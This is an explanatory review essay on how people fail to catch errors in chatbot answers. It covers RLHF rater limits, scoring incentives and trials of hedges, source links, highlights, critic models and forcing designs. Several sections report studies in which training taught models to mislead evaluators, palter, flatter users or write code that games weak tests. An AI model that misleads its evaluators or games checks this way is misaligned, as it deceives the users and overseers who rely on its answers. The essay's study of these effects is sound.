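They had at least two chances to avoid this. Before the trip, they could have called the local ranger station, which might have corrected both the packing list and the timetable. They could also have turned back at noon, when they were already an hour behind schedule and had not reached the summit. That would have made the shortage of supplies much less serious, whatever Gemini had told them.

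Jefferson Public Radio's *Mount Shasta hikers relied on AI. Their trip ended in a rescue* (2026) quotes Nick Meyers, the lead climbing ranger, as saying that the information from Gemini "wasn't terrible" and reports his view that the hikers had also made bad decisions. The public accounts of Gemini's advice come from the hikers, who may have misremembered it or wanted to shift some of the blame. Depending on what they asked, the advice may also have been reasonable for an eight-hour climb. The case is therefore reasonable evidence that people rely on chatbots to plan dangerous trips, but weak evidence that a false statement caused the accident.

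### Counting incidents

Ibrahim and colleagues looked for a broader pattern in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and near misses. They used three language models, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, to assess from the titles and descriptions of 1,339 incidents whether people had relied on an AI system without adequate checking or supervision. All three identified such reliance in 147 incidents, or 11%. These incidents involve all kinds of AI, not just chatbots.

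One of the researchers then labelled 100 incidents without seeing the models' answers, and agreed with the models on 78. The models had found overreliance in 37 of the 100, and the researcher agreed on 26 of those. The researcher also found overreliance in 11 of the 63 that the models had labelled negative. If these rates held across the whole database, about 311 incidents (23%) would involve overreliance, roughly twice the models' count. This estimate is rough because it depends on one person's judgement of 100 cases. The published description also says that half of the sample had positive labels, which does not match the 37 in the results.

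Even with better labels, the share would not measure how common overreliance is among users. The database consists mostly of news articles, and *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) notes that people systematically underreport harm from AI. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) adds that the interests and judgement of submitters and reviewers can affect which incidents are included and how they are classified.

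An incident also enters the database only after someone notices a problem, so errors that leave evidence are more likely to be included. A search can show that a cited court case or book does not exist, and the document that cites it remains as proof. The omission of an unfavourable precedent from a brief is harder to detect because there is no false citation to check.

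## Experiments with the people who rate answers for training

Developers use people's judgements of answers to train chatbots, so an error that one rater misses can affect many later answers. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Raters compare answers to the same question and pick the one they prefer. A second program, the reward model, learns to predict their choices by giving each answer a score. Developers then adjust the chatbot so that its answers score higher. They use a reward model because paying people to judge every answer during training would cost too much.

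### How a missed error earns a reward

Suppose a rater compares two answers, one correct and cautious, the other fluent and wrong (the figures here are invented). The rater has a chance d of spotting the error. A rater who spots it picks the correct answer, and a rater who misses it picks the fluent one 70% of the time. So

P(wrong answer wins) = 0.7 × (1 − d)

An answer containing an error wins more than half of its comparisons when fewer than about 29% of raters spot the error. An answer with an obvious error that 80% of raters spot wins 14% of comparisons, while one with a subtle error that 10% spot wins 63%.

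Reward models commonly treat the chance that one answer beats another as a function of the gap between their scores:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Scores that matched the raters' choices would put the answer with the obvious error 1.8 below the correct answer and the answer with the subtle error 0.5 above it. Training on those scores would discourage the obvious error and encourage the subtle one. The chatbot might make fewer errors overall, but the remaining ones would be harder to spot. Training pushes the chatbot towards whichever answer scores higher, so it doesn't just reproduce the raters' 63–37 split. Developers usually limit how far the chatbot can move from its starting point, which weakens this effect.

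Hiring more raters would not solve the problem. If seven raters judged independently and the majority decided, the answer with the subtle error would win 77% of the time instead of 63%. Voting also amplified a common mistake when students sorted images of blood cells. Raising d would help more, for example by giving raters more time or critiques written by another model. *When Your AIs Deceive You* describes a related problem, in which raters who see only part of what an AI did overestimate the result and give it overly positive feedback.

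### The first direct test

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this kind of training makes errors harder for people to catch. They compared people's judgements of answers that two small models, now long out of date, gave before and after training.

In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The researchers gave 35 evaluators the passage and three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to judge whether a program worked, and could run it on their own tests. Evaluators in both tasks earned more for correct judgements.

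The researchers trained the reading model with two reward models. One had learned from general preferences on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models, and the other from people's ratings of arguments about the same kind of passage. There were too few human ratings of programs to build a reward model for the programming task, so the researchers rewarded a program if it passed the two simplest available tests. This rule agreed with the evaluators' judgements almost as well as the evaluators agreed with one another.

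| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Judgements that were wrong | Wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, ratings of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely changed, so better answers do not explain the rise in approval. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. With the second reward model, evaluators were less accurate than random guessing.

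Evaluators also seem to have become worse at telling correct programs from wrong ones, not just less suspicious. If they had only become less suspicious, they would have rejected fewer correct programs as well as fewer wrong ones. But if the share of correct programs stayed exactly the same, the rises in approvals and mistaken judgements imply that evaluators approved wrong programs in about 14 more cases per hundred and rejected correct ones as often as before. They spent slightly longer on each program and wrote slightly more tests, so they weren't making less effort.

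After training, the reading model argued for wrong answers more consistently and invented more convincing evidence. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the tests evaluators tended to write. One such program passed all of an evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set but usually failed the evaluator's first test.

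### Flaws in the experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that major bugs may explain much of this result. Their fuller account, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, reports that the training code for the reading task kept only the first 482 tokens (words or pieces of words) of passages that averaged about 5,000, so the model usually lacked the information it needed to answer. The reward model received none of the passage, so it could score how persuasive an argument sounded but not whether it was true.

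The critics reran the training with a newer model that could take in the whole passage, gave the passage to the reward model too, and had the model reason before answering. Reward and accuracy then rose together. When they left out text again but kept the other changes, accuracy was much lower, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. The missing text clearly mattered, but the rerun can't show that it alone caused the original result.

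Wen replied that training software often shortens texts and that real raters can't check a long article in a few minutes. These are reasonable grounds for using a reward model that doesn't see the passage, but weaker grounds for training a chatbot to answer questions about a passage it mostly hasn't received.

The critics reran only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human judgements. They found that the code also cut off about 30% of the programming problems, but they would be somewhat surprised if that explained most of the effect in programming. Wen's evaluators did have the passages, and still approved more wrong answers after training. The experiment is therefore good evidence that training with a reward that can't detect falsehood leads to errors that people miss, but weak evidence of how often this happens in well-run training. Models that Wen and colleagues trained on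 true correctness became more accurate and misled people far less often when they were wrong.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found a similar trade-off. RLHF increased the share of answers with a perfect satisfaction rating by 48%, to more than 80%. In a test on political topics, it also increased weasel words by about 9.8% and paltering by about 4%. Paltering, which means misleading someone with literally true statements, is one way to produce a partially correct answer. The experiment measured the language of the answers, not whether readers formed false beliefs.

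### Errors on easy and hard questions

In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) found little sign that raters grew more suspicious as questions got harder, though doing so might have helped them. They collected about 4.2 million answers from 32 models, the newest of which were 2023 versions of GPT-4, and sorted the answers into correct, incorrect and avoidant (the model gave no real answer). The questions covered addition, anagrams, geography, science and practical tasks such as rearranging a schedule.

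The researchers estimated each question's difficulty as the percentage of people expected to fail it, which was about 18% for unscrambling "efe" and 97% for "elmtweoascnednkg" (acknowledgements). They then asked people, mostly non-experts, to mark models' answers as correct, incorrect or avoidant, or to say they were unsure.

Errors became more common on harder questions, but people did not reject more answers to match. They often marked wrong answers as right even on questions they could recognise as difficult. Such mistakes were rare enough for people's checks to offer much protection only on easy additions and a wider range of anagrams. Both are easy to verify. For example, anyone can compare the letters of an anagram with the proposed word. Wout Schellaert, one of the researchers, concluded that "user supervision to correct errors is not the solution", according to AlphaGalileo's *Large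 artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable*. But the anagram results suggest that supervision works where checking is quick.

The study also found that models trained with human feedback or similar methods gave more correct answers than raw models but also more incorrect ones, because they avoided fewer questions. Much of the raw models' avoidance was text that did not answer the question, rather than an "I don't know". The drop in avoidance therefore did not reflect fewer admissions of ignorance, but it did replace visible failures with less visible ones.

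Later work supports part of this finding. Zhou and colleagues collected dozens of similar failures from newer models, including o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but describe the examples as anecdotal. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) removed faulty questions from tests that models seemed to have mastered. On most of these tests, the faulty questions had caused most of the apparent errors, but almost every model still made some real mistakes on almost every test. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) compared ordinary accuracy with a stricter score for handling varied versions of the same instruction. Under the stricter score, GPT-5 fell from 96.0% to 88.0% on one type of instruction, and the smaller Qwen3-32B fell from 83.1% to 40.0%. These results concern how often newer models fail and don't show whether people have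 become any better at noticing.

### Ratings from ordinary users

Chatbots also collect feedback from users, often through thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. No good public figure seems to exist for how often people press them. A low rate would matter less if the feedback came from typical users, but users who don't notice an error have no reason to report it.

Suppose 1,000 users receive a wrong answer and 200 notice. If 5% of those who notice press thumbs-down and 2% of the rest press thumbs-up, the answer gets 10 negative ratings and 16 positive ones (these figures are invented too). A developer who trained only on the ratings would reward the error. A developer who also counted silence as satisfaction would do worse, since 990 of the 1,000 users did not complain. In the chat logs that Potts and Sudhof studied, users did not object to at least half of the failures.

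Developers can instead leave out unrated answers or look for indirect signs of failure, such as a user repeating a question, but neither approach helps when the user believed the error.

Results from paid raters may not apply to users. Raters may have instructions, sources and time to check answers, while users know what they needed but often don't know whether the answer was true. Chandna and colleagues stress this difference and doubt that Wen's experiment shows much about training on paid ratings, but they say that optimising for user feedback has already led deployed systems to mislead people.

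### Checks that do not need a reader

Some rewards don't depend on anyone noticing an error. A developer can run a program on a set of tests, compare a mathematical result with a known answer, or use software that verifies every step of a formal proof. Wen's models improved when training rewarded actual correctness, which for programs meant passing every test in sets that averaged 34 tests each.

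The checks have to be thorough. A program that fails on one input in ten would pass two random tests 81% of the time, but would pass 34 tests only about 3% of the time (0.9³⁴). Training on two simple tests therefore has much the same weakness as training on a hurried rater's judgement. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studies automated checks that pass wrong answers during training. A proof checker can fail in a different way, by confirming a proof of a statement that isn't quite the one the user asked about.

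Many everyday answers have no such test. Software could check the interval between paracetamol doses against a trusted reference, but it could penalise an answer for omitting the warning about flu remedies only if someone had already listed that warning as necessary.

### Scoring rules that reward guessing

Even a check that catches every wrong answer can encourage a chatbot to guess. In the OpenAI paper *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues point out that most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with any chance of being right therefore has a higher expected score than admitting doubt. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit.

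Their remedy is to subtract t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer and tell the model so. If p is the chance that an answer is right, its expected score is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. With t set at 0.75, an error costs three points. A model that is 60% likely to be right would lose 0.6 points on average by answering, so it should decline, whereas under ordinary scoring it would gain 0.6 by answering.

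Ranking models by accuracy alone can be misleading. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) report that OpenAI's o4-mini scored slightly higher for accuracy than GPT-5-mini on a test of factual questions. But o4-mini answered almost every question and was wrong more than three-quarters of the time, while GPT-5-mini declined more often and made far fewer errors.

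They also gave four leading models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, 4,326 factual questions with the scoring rule stated. The models declined more often as the penalty for errors rose, but when the penalty was three or nine points, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by declining every question. Having the model answer twice and decline if the two answers disagreed reduced errors. This lowered scores under the ordinary rule but raised them at every penalty tested when the rule was stated.

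This is good evidence that ordinary scoring discourages a useful precaution. It doesn't show how much of chatbots' guessing comes from this scoring, because the experiment changed the instructions and the scores without training any models.

*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) objects that better scoring can't solve the problem, because a language model cannot detect when its answer has no basis in fact. On this view, "I don't know" is just another phrase that a model learns to produce in certain contexts. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues instead that hallucinations are avoidable because models can decline to answer. The evidence doesn't fully support either view. Checking two answers against each other removes errors, and Steyvers and colleagues found that models' internal confidence was higher for right answers than for wrong ones. But the four models' negative scores show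 that they were poor at deciding when to decline.

A more practical objection is that models may respond to the wording of a rule rather than to the penalty. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of small open models. Telling them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised the share of questions they declined from 20% to 91% at a threshold of 0.75. With that instruction, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 should have made them decline more, but the share fell by 0.8 percentage points. The models barely responded to the threshold even when the prompt gave them the probability that their answer was right. Larger models may do better, as the four leading ones did, but a high rate of "I don't know" doesn't prove a model is weighing its chance of being wrong.

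Changing the reward during training may work better than giving the model a rule afterwards. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) added a reward for "I don't know" to training with automatically checked answers. Moderate rewards significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, especially in larger models. If the reward is too large, a model can learn to decline every question.

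These rules also suit short questions better than long answers. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their categories of correct, incorrect and "I don't know" ignore how serious an error is. If one false detail makes a whole answer incorrect, a reply with 19 true claims and one false one scores the same as an entirely false reply. Scoring each claim separately would avoid this, but a chatbot could then raise its score by leaving out anything doubtful, including a warning the user needed.

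## Trials of showing doubt, sources and criticism beside the answer

A chatbot can answer a question and help the reader judge the answer, instead of declining or answering as if certain. Researchers have tested four kinds of help: wording that expresses doubt, marks on doubtful passages, links to sources, and criticism from a second model. In several of the trials, half the answers were wrong, so the overall scores don't reliably show how well the same help would work with an ordinary chatbot.

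### Wording that expresses doubt

If the chatbot had written "I'm not sure, but doses should be at least three hours apart", the person with the headache would have had a reason to check the packet. In general, such phrases work only if readers react to them and if they appear mainly on wrong answers.

*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that people relied on an answer more often when the phrase introducing it expressed more confidence. The rate was 4% for "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% for "I am certain it's". The rates are all multiples of 4%, so there may have been only 25 judgements per phrase, but differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance.

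Models' own hedges are a poor guide to their errors. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), language models hedged, unprompted, on 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. If a hedge counts as a rejection, the models had a d′ of about 0.5 for detecting their own errors, similar to Shaw and Nave's participants. A reader who discarded every hedged answer would still miss three-quarters of the errors, and 36% of the discarded answers would be right.

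The models also rarely pointed out when a question left out information, such as who "she" is in "How much can she take?" Of 471 answers to such questions, only 27 mentioned the missing information or stated an assumption before answering, and 52.0% were wrong.

Kim, Liao and colleagues (*I'm Not Sure, But*, 2024) tested how hedges affect people's decisions. They asked 404 American adults eight yes-or-no medical questions and let them look up anything they liked. Most participants also saw answers presented as coming from a fictional search engine but adapted from real replies by Microsoft's Copilot. Half of these answers were wrong. For two groups, half the answers opened with doubt, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems to me") or impersonally ("It's not clear, but it seems like"). The researchers placed these phrases at random, so their presence did not indicate which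 answers were wrong.

People who saw only plain answers were right 63.9% of the time. First-person doubt raised this to 72.8%, while impersonal doubt raised it to 67.9%, which is not a reliable improvement. People without the AI were right most often, at 74.2%, and took 1.57 minutes per question, compared with 2.13 for those with plain answers. Nearly all of them searched the internet, compared with about a fifth of people with plain answers. First-person doubt therefore undid most of the harm from a very unreliable assistant, but did not make using it better than having no AI.

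The two wordings may have had different effects because people interpreted them differently. When asked why the system expressed doubt, 20.7% of the first-person group blamed the AI's limitations, compared with 7.4% of the impersonal group, who more often blamed a hard question or conflicting information. First-person doubt also lowered people's average willingness to use the system from 3.25 to 2.91 out of 5. A company could therefore lose users by adding it, even if those users made fewer mistakes.

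Hedges can't help users spot errors that a model states without hedging, which were most of the errors reported in *Wrong with Confidence*. A single hedge at the top of a long answer also doesn't show which claim is doubtful.

### Warnings that never change

Many chatbots display a fixed notice that they can make mistakes. The notice may make readers more suspicious in general, but it doesn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones, because it is the same beside both.

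The largest of these trials, *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), had 2,610 people use a sycophantic chatbot, one that tended to flatter and agree with them. Some saw a banner above the chat throughout the conversation. A banner that only identified the system as AI made no detectable difference to how people perceived it. Banners that warned of sycophancy made it seem less objective but had limited effect on how much its advice influenced people. The trial did not concern factual errors, so it is only indirect evidence about them.

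Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, collected 378 ratings from 52 people and found that a disclaimer's position and boldness made no reliable difference to how much people said it influenced them. This is weak evidence. People who saw no disclaimer still rated its influence at 3.12 out of 5, compared with 3.40 for the highest-rated version, so the question can hardly have measured the disclaimer's effect. One respondent trusted the information more because they thought the disclaimer showed that the AI was aware of its limitations.

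The warning icon in Liao and Sundar's experiment did not by itself make people more sceptical. However, *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* cites a study by Metzger and colleagues in which disclaimers about a model's limitations reduced excessive trust.

### How software finds doubtful passages

Marks within an answer can direct the reader to the part that most needs checking. One way to place them uses the probabilities that a language model assigns to tokens as it writes. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, the software scored each word by averaging the logarithms of its tokens' probabilities, converting the average back into a probability and subtracting the result from 1. For a word made of three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8, the score is

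1 − (0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8)^(1/3) ≈ 0.29

These probabilities reflect doubt about wording as well as facts. A model might give "four" a probability of 0.5 and "4" a probability of 0.45 because either fits. The word would then get a high score for doubt, although the model gave the number itself a probability of at least 0.95.

Semantic entropy avoids this problem by comparing meanings instead of words. Software asks the model the same question several times, groups the replies that mean the same thing, and calculates

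entropy = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of replies in group i. Suppose the software asks ten times how far apart doses of paracetamol should be. Seven replies say four hours, two say three hours and one says six. The entropy is

−(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.80

in units called nats. If all ten replies agree, the entropy is 0, and if all ten differ, it is about 2.30.

The formula ignores which group is right. Seven replies of "three hours", two of "four" and one of "six" would also give 0.80. If all ten were "three hours", the entropy would be 0 and the error would go unmarked. The method can therefore find errors that a model makes inconsistently, but not ones that it makes every time. The model must also answer repeatedly, which takes more computation.

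### How readers respond to the marks

*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* tested three ways of showing doubt on 192 Americans who had degrees but no medical job. Each person answered eight hard medical questions using answers from GPT-4o-mini, half of which were wrong. One group saw no sign of doubt. The other groups saw a single score for the whole answer, a diagram that scored each step of the reasoning, or the answer with its doubtful words shaded red.

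Shading the words made people agree with the AI more often, 73.0% of the time compared with 67.4% in the group shown no sign of doubt. The other two displays did not reliably change agreement. None of the three improved accuracy, which was between 62 and 66% in all four groups. Shading some words may have raised agreement by making the unshaded ones look approved. The scores may also have been misleading, since models' confidence scores are often too high when their answers are wrong.

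The diagram reduced checking. People who saw it opened links on about 32% of questions, compared with 56% in the group shown no sign of doubt, and searched the web on 25% instead of 34%. (The figures differ somewhat between the paper's text and its tables.) One participant did not check because the tool seemed to summarise all the key information. People seem to have used the diagram in place of outside evidence, though it came from the same model as the answer.

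An earlier study, *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023), had a much better result. Spatharioti and colleagues asked people to find out which of two cars had more luggage space for its length. In the first of two experiments, 90 people used either an ordinary search engine or one based on a language model. On routine comparisons, people using the language model were about as accurate and took half as long (1.6 minutes instead of 3.4). But for one car, the model tended to give the space with the rear seats up, although the task specified seats down. On that comparison, 47% of people using the model chose correctly, compared with 93% of people using the ordinary search engine. Nobody who received the wrong figure looked it up again, although it was strangely small for a large car.

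In the second experiment, 120 people used the language model. One group saw a measurement in red if the model gave it a probability of 50% or less, and another also saw the more probable measurements in green. On the hard comparison, 26% of people without highlighting chose correctly, compared with 53% with red alone and 58% with both colours. Highlighting helped mainly by prompting people to search again. Among people who began by asking for the whole comparison, 15 of 31 with highlighting asked a useful follow-up question, compared with 2 of 19 without it.

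The conditions favoured highlighting. The researchers chose a comparison on which the model was likely to give a wrong figure and assign it a low probability, so that the error would appear in red. They also gave the model the correct measurements for every search except the first on that comparison, so people who searched again got good information. Even so, more than 40% of people with highlighting chose the wrong car. The experiment shows that readers respond to a well-placed mark, but it does not show that word probabilities usually put marks in the right place.

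Highlights may be better placed if they rely on a measure of doubt other than token probability. *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2023) tested two kinds of highlighting on AI-written code with 30 programmers. One marked the tokens with the lowest generation probability, and the other marked those that a second model predicted a programmer would edit. Highlights based on predicted edits led to faster work and more targeted changes. Programmers also wanted an explanation of each highlight, since a coloured token doesn't show what is wrong with it. Predicting edits suits code because programmers routinely correct it, but users who believe a wrong answer about medicine leave few corrections to learn from.

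### Links to sources

A link lets the reader check a claim against something other than the chatbot. In the 2025 experiment by Kim and colleagues, links helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, but explanations did not. When answers already had an explanation, as chatbots' answers usually do, adding links lowered agreement with wrong answers from 82.8% to 76.9%. Agreement with right answers barely changed, from 78.2% to 79.9%.

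Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link, and 45 opened at least one for each of the four answers that had them. When the answer was wrong, people who opened a source still gave the right answer only 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who did not. Careful people may have been more likely to open a source, so the sources may not account for all of the difference.

The links in this experiment were also better than many that users get. They were all real and relevant, and the pages were mostly accurate, but in the audit by Onweller and colleagues the cited pages often did not support the claim. Links can also reassure people who don't open them. When a wrong answer had no explanation, adding links raised people's confidence in their final answer from 4.92 to 5.43 on a seven-point scale.

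How often people open sources depends on the setting. People opened them for 26% of the answers with links in the 2025 experiment and for 31 to 35% in the 2024 trial of worded doubt by Kim and colleagues. The rate was higher in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, at 56%, possibly because the page displayed its tools for checking prominently. In the 2024 trial, people said they had based their answer on the links 64 to 72% of the time. Some may have read only the titles, since one participant assumed that an answer was right if a link's title agreed with it. All of these rates come from experiments, and people may open fewer sources in everyday use.

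### Contradictions and the case for easy checking

In the 2025 experiment, people were less likely to accept a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself. They still agreed with it 69.7% of the time, compared with about 73% for wrong answers with no explanation. The contradiction seems to have cancelled the explanation's persuasive effect without making people much more suspicious.

Contradictions can also appear between replies. Before the main experiment, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT. One participant noticed that ChatGPT had given both 2008 and 2006 as the year of Tesla's first car, questioned it three more times and reached the right answer. Semantic entropy measures this kind of disagreement, so a chatbot could deliberately show it to users. The researchers consider highlighting inconsistencies promising, but they did not test it.

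*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation is useful only to the extent that it lets people verify the AI's answer. Explanations rarely help a person and an AI do better together than either would alone, and Fok and Weld think this is because most tasks don't allow easy verification, whatever the explanation.

The trials of links and contradictions support the first part of this argument. Readers can use a link to check an answer, and a contradiction lets them find an error without leaving the page. The diagram of reasoning steps offered neither kind of help and did not improve accuracy. But people don't always check an answer even when it is easy to do so, and many accepted answers that contradicted themselves. The claim that most tasks are hard to verify also seems to fit predictions, such as whether a patient will relapse, better than facts. If the chatbot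 links to the right page, a person can check in seconds how long to wait between doses of paracetamol.

### Criticism from a second model

A second model can read the question and answer and write down what seems wrong. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) describe CriticGPT, which OpenAI built from a model in the GPT-4 family to help the people who rate answers for training. Paid reviewers inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and described each bug. They then rated several critiques of the altered code, partly on whether the critiques caught the known bug. This was easier to judge because the reviewers already knew about the inserted bugs. The researchers used the ratings to train the critic by RLHF.

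CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers did. The reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each review. On code with naturally occurring errors, people preferred the models' critiques to human ones 63% of the time. The human reviewers were a sample of those who worked on ChatGPT, and the researchers think some people could do better than the models.

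The critic also reported nonexistent bugs and flagged trivial points much more often than people did. Critiques with more claims caught more bugs but contained more false alarms. Reviewers who started from CriticGPT's critique, often deleting some of its comments, missed fewer problems than people working alone but raised more false alarms, though fewer than CriticGPT did alone.

McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on training answers, mostly not code, that a first rater had called "flawless". When the critic reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer with the critique in view, and in 24% of these cases agreed that the critique had found a serious fault. Second raters who judged "flawless" answers without critiques gave similarly low ratings only 6% of the time.

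This is good evidence that raters let serious errors through, but it doesn't show the critic made people four times as good at finding them. The 24% covers only answers in which the critic had reported a problem, so a larger share of them probably contained one. Some reviewers may also have believed a false criticism.

False alarms matter more when errors are rare. As an invented example, suppose 50 of 1,000 answers are wrong, and a critic flags 80% of the wrong answers and 20% of the right ones. It would flag 40 wrong answers and 190 right ones, so only 17% of its flags would be correct. Users might learn to ignore it, as people do with oversensitive alarms. CriticGPT's reviewers were paid to sort good criticisms from bad, but a novice who can't judge the chatbot's answer may be no better at judging a criticism of it.

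A critic model can miss an error if it has learned the same error as the model it is checking, which is more likely when developers build both from the same base model. CriticGPT's tests used short pieces of code, so they don't show how well it finds faults spread across a large program. OpenAI did not test whether training on ratings made with CriticGPT's help produces a better chatbot.

### Errors caught, false alarms and time

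The table compares trials that recorded people's decisions on both right and wrong answers. Each arrow runs from the result without the method to the result with it. For worded doubt, both results come from the same group, which saw plain and hedged answers.

| Method | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | Minutes per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-person doubt (Kim and colleagues, 2024) | 44% → 52% | 8% → 11% | 2.00 → 2.19 |
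| Impersonal doubt (same trial) | 33% → 48% | 5% → 17% | 1.84 → 2.23 |
| One score for the answer (*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*) | 48% → 45% | 17% → 23% | No reliable change |
| Scores for reasoning steps (same trial) | 48% → 48% | 17% → 18% | No reliable change |
| Shaded words (same trial) | 48% → 43% | 17% → 11% | No reliable change |
| Links, no explanation (Kim and colleagues, 2025) | 22% → 32% | 33% → 27% | 0.97 → 1.32 |
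| Links, with explanation (same trial) | 17% → 23% | 22% → 20% | 1.07 → 1.37 |

Only links made people reject more wrong answers without also making them reject more right ones. Links raised d′, which measures how well people told right answers from wrong ones, by about 0.5 without an explanation and about 0.3 with one. They hardly changed the criterion, which measures people's overall tendency to accept or reject answers. People took about 20 seconds longer per question, which is easier to justify for a medical answer than for a trivial one.

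Hedges mainly made people more suspicious. The first-person phrase lowered the criterion (the threshold for judging an answer wrong) from about 0.8 to 0.6 and left d′ (the ability to tell wrong answers from right ones) at about 1.3. Phrases placed at random would be expected to have this effect, since they give no information about which answers are wrong.

Hedges that appeared only on wrong answers would do better, in line with the simulation by Steyvers and colleagues. If people reacted to them as they did in this trial, they would reject 52% of wrong answers and 8% of right ones. They would still accept nearly half of the wrong answers, though they might pay more attention to hedges once they learned that these were reliable.

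The rows don't allow a fair comparison of the methods, because the questions and participants differed. In the 2025 experiment, people were not allowed to search the internet, so links were their only way to check. The table leaves out highlighting in car search because, although it roughly doubled correct choices on the comparison with an error, there was no equivalent test of false alarms. It also leaves out CriticGPT, because McAleese and colleagues measured the quality of critiques instead of how often people wrongly rejected a sound answer.

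Omissions are difficult for all four methods. Shading can't mark a warning that isn't there, and a hedge doesn't show what is missing. Repeated sampling could help if software compared the replies and showed the reader that six of the ten mentioned flu remedies while the displayed one did not. Semantic entropy, as usually calculated, doesn't do this. A link can help if the reader reads beyond the sentence they came to check, since a good page on paracetamol will include the warning.

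Of the three, only criticism can directly identify what an answer leaves out. McAleese and colleagues asked reviewers whether each critique had missed any serious problem, but they did not separately report how well CriticGPT found omissions in answers. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, AI graders of clinical notes were much worse at finding omissions than false content.

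## Trials of changing how people check

Some methods leave the AI's answer as it is and change what the reader does with it. An app can make people commit to their own answer before it shows the AI's, or an employer can decide which claims staff have to check. These methods take time, and any method that makes people override an AI more often will probably make them reject some good advice too. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI was right 75% of the time, and people overrode it on 30.5% of trials. About two-thirds of those overrides rejected correct advice.

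### Making people think first

A cognitive forcing function interrupts a quick judgement and makes someone think at the moment of deciding. Medicine already used checklists and diagnostic time-outs for this purpose when Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied the idea to AI advice in *To Trust or to Think*. They showed 199 Americans photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting, low-carbohydrate one. On a quarter of the questions, a simulated AI overlooked that ingredient and suggested replacing another.

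Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately. The forcing designs made people answer first and then revise, wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, or click a button to see it.

| | No AI | Immediate advice | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice of ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
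| Found the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing recovered a little under half of the accuracy that people lost to wrong advice, but did not reliably improve overall accuracy. When the advice was good, the averages imply that people found the right ingredient on about 72% of questions if they saw the advice immediately, and 67% with forcing. If that drop is real and the same rates held for an AI that was wrong 5% of the time, forcing would lower overall accuracy by about four percentage points. Forcing would still be worthwhile if following bad advice did more than five times as much harm as ignoring good advice.

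People rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64), but not as more difficult. People who did better when the AI was wrong tended to trust and like it less. Buçinca and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off between effectiveness and popularity, though people who notice an AI's mistakes also have good reason to like it less.

The researchers also report that forcing helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than those who don't. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised success on the whole task, which included choosing a good replacement, from 2% to 11% in the first group and from 3% to 6% in the second, though the second rise could be due to chance. Both groups became much better at finding the right ingredient to replace, with success rising from 8% to 29% in the first group and from 9% to 26% in the second. The three forcing designs did not differ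 reliably, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer the 30-second wait to a button.

### Forcing with language models

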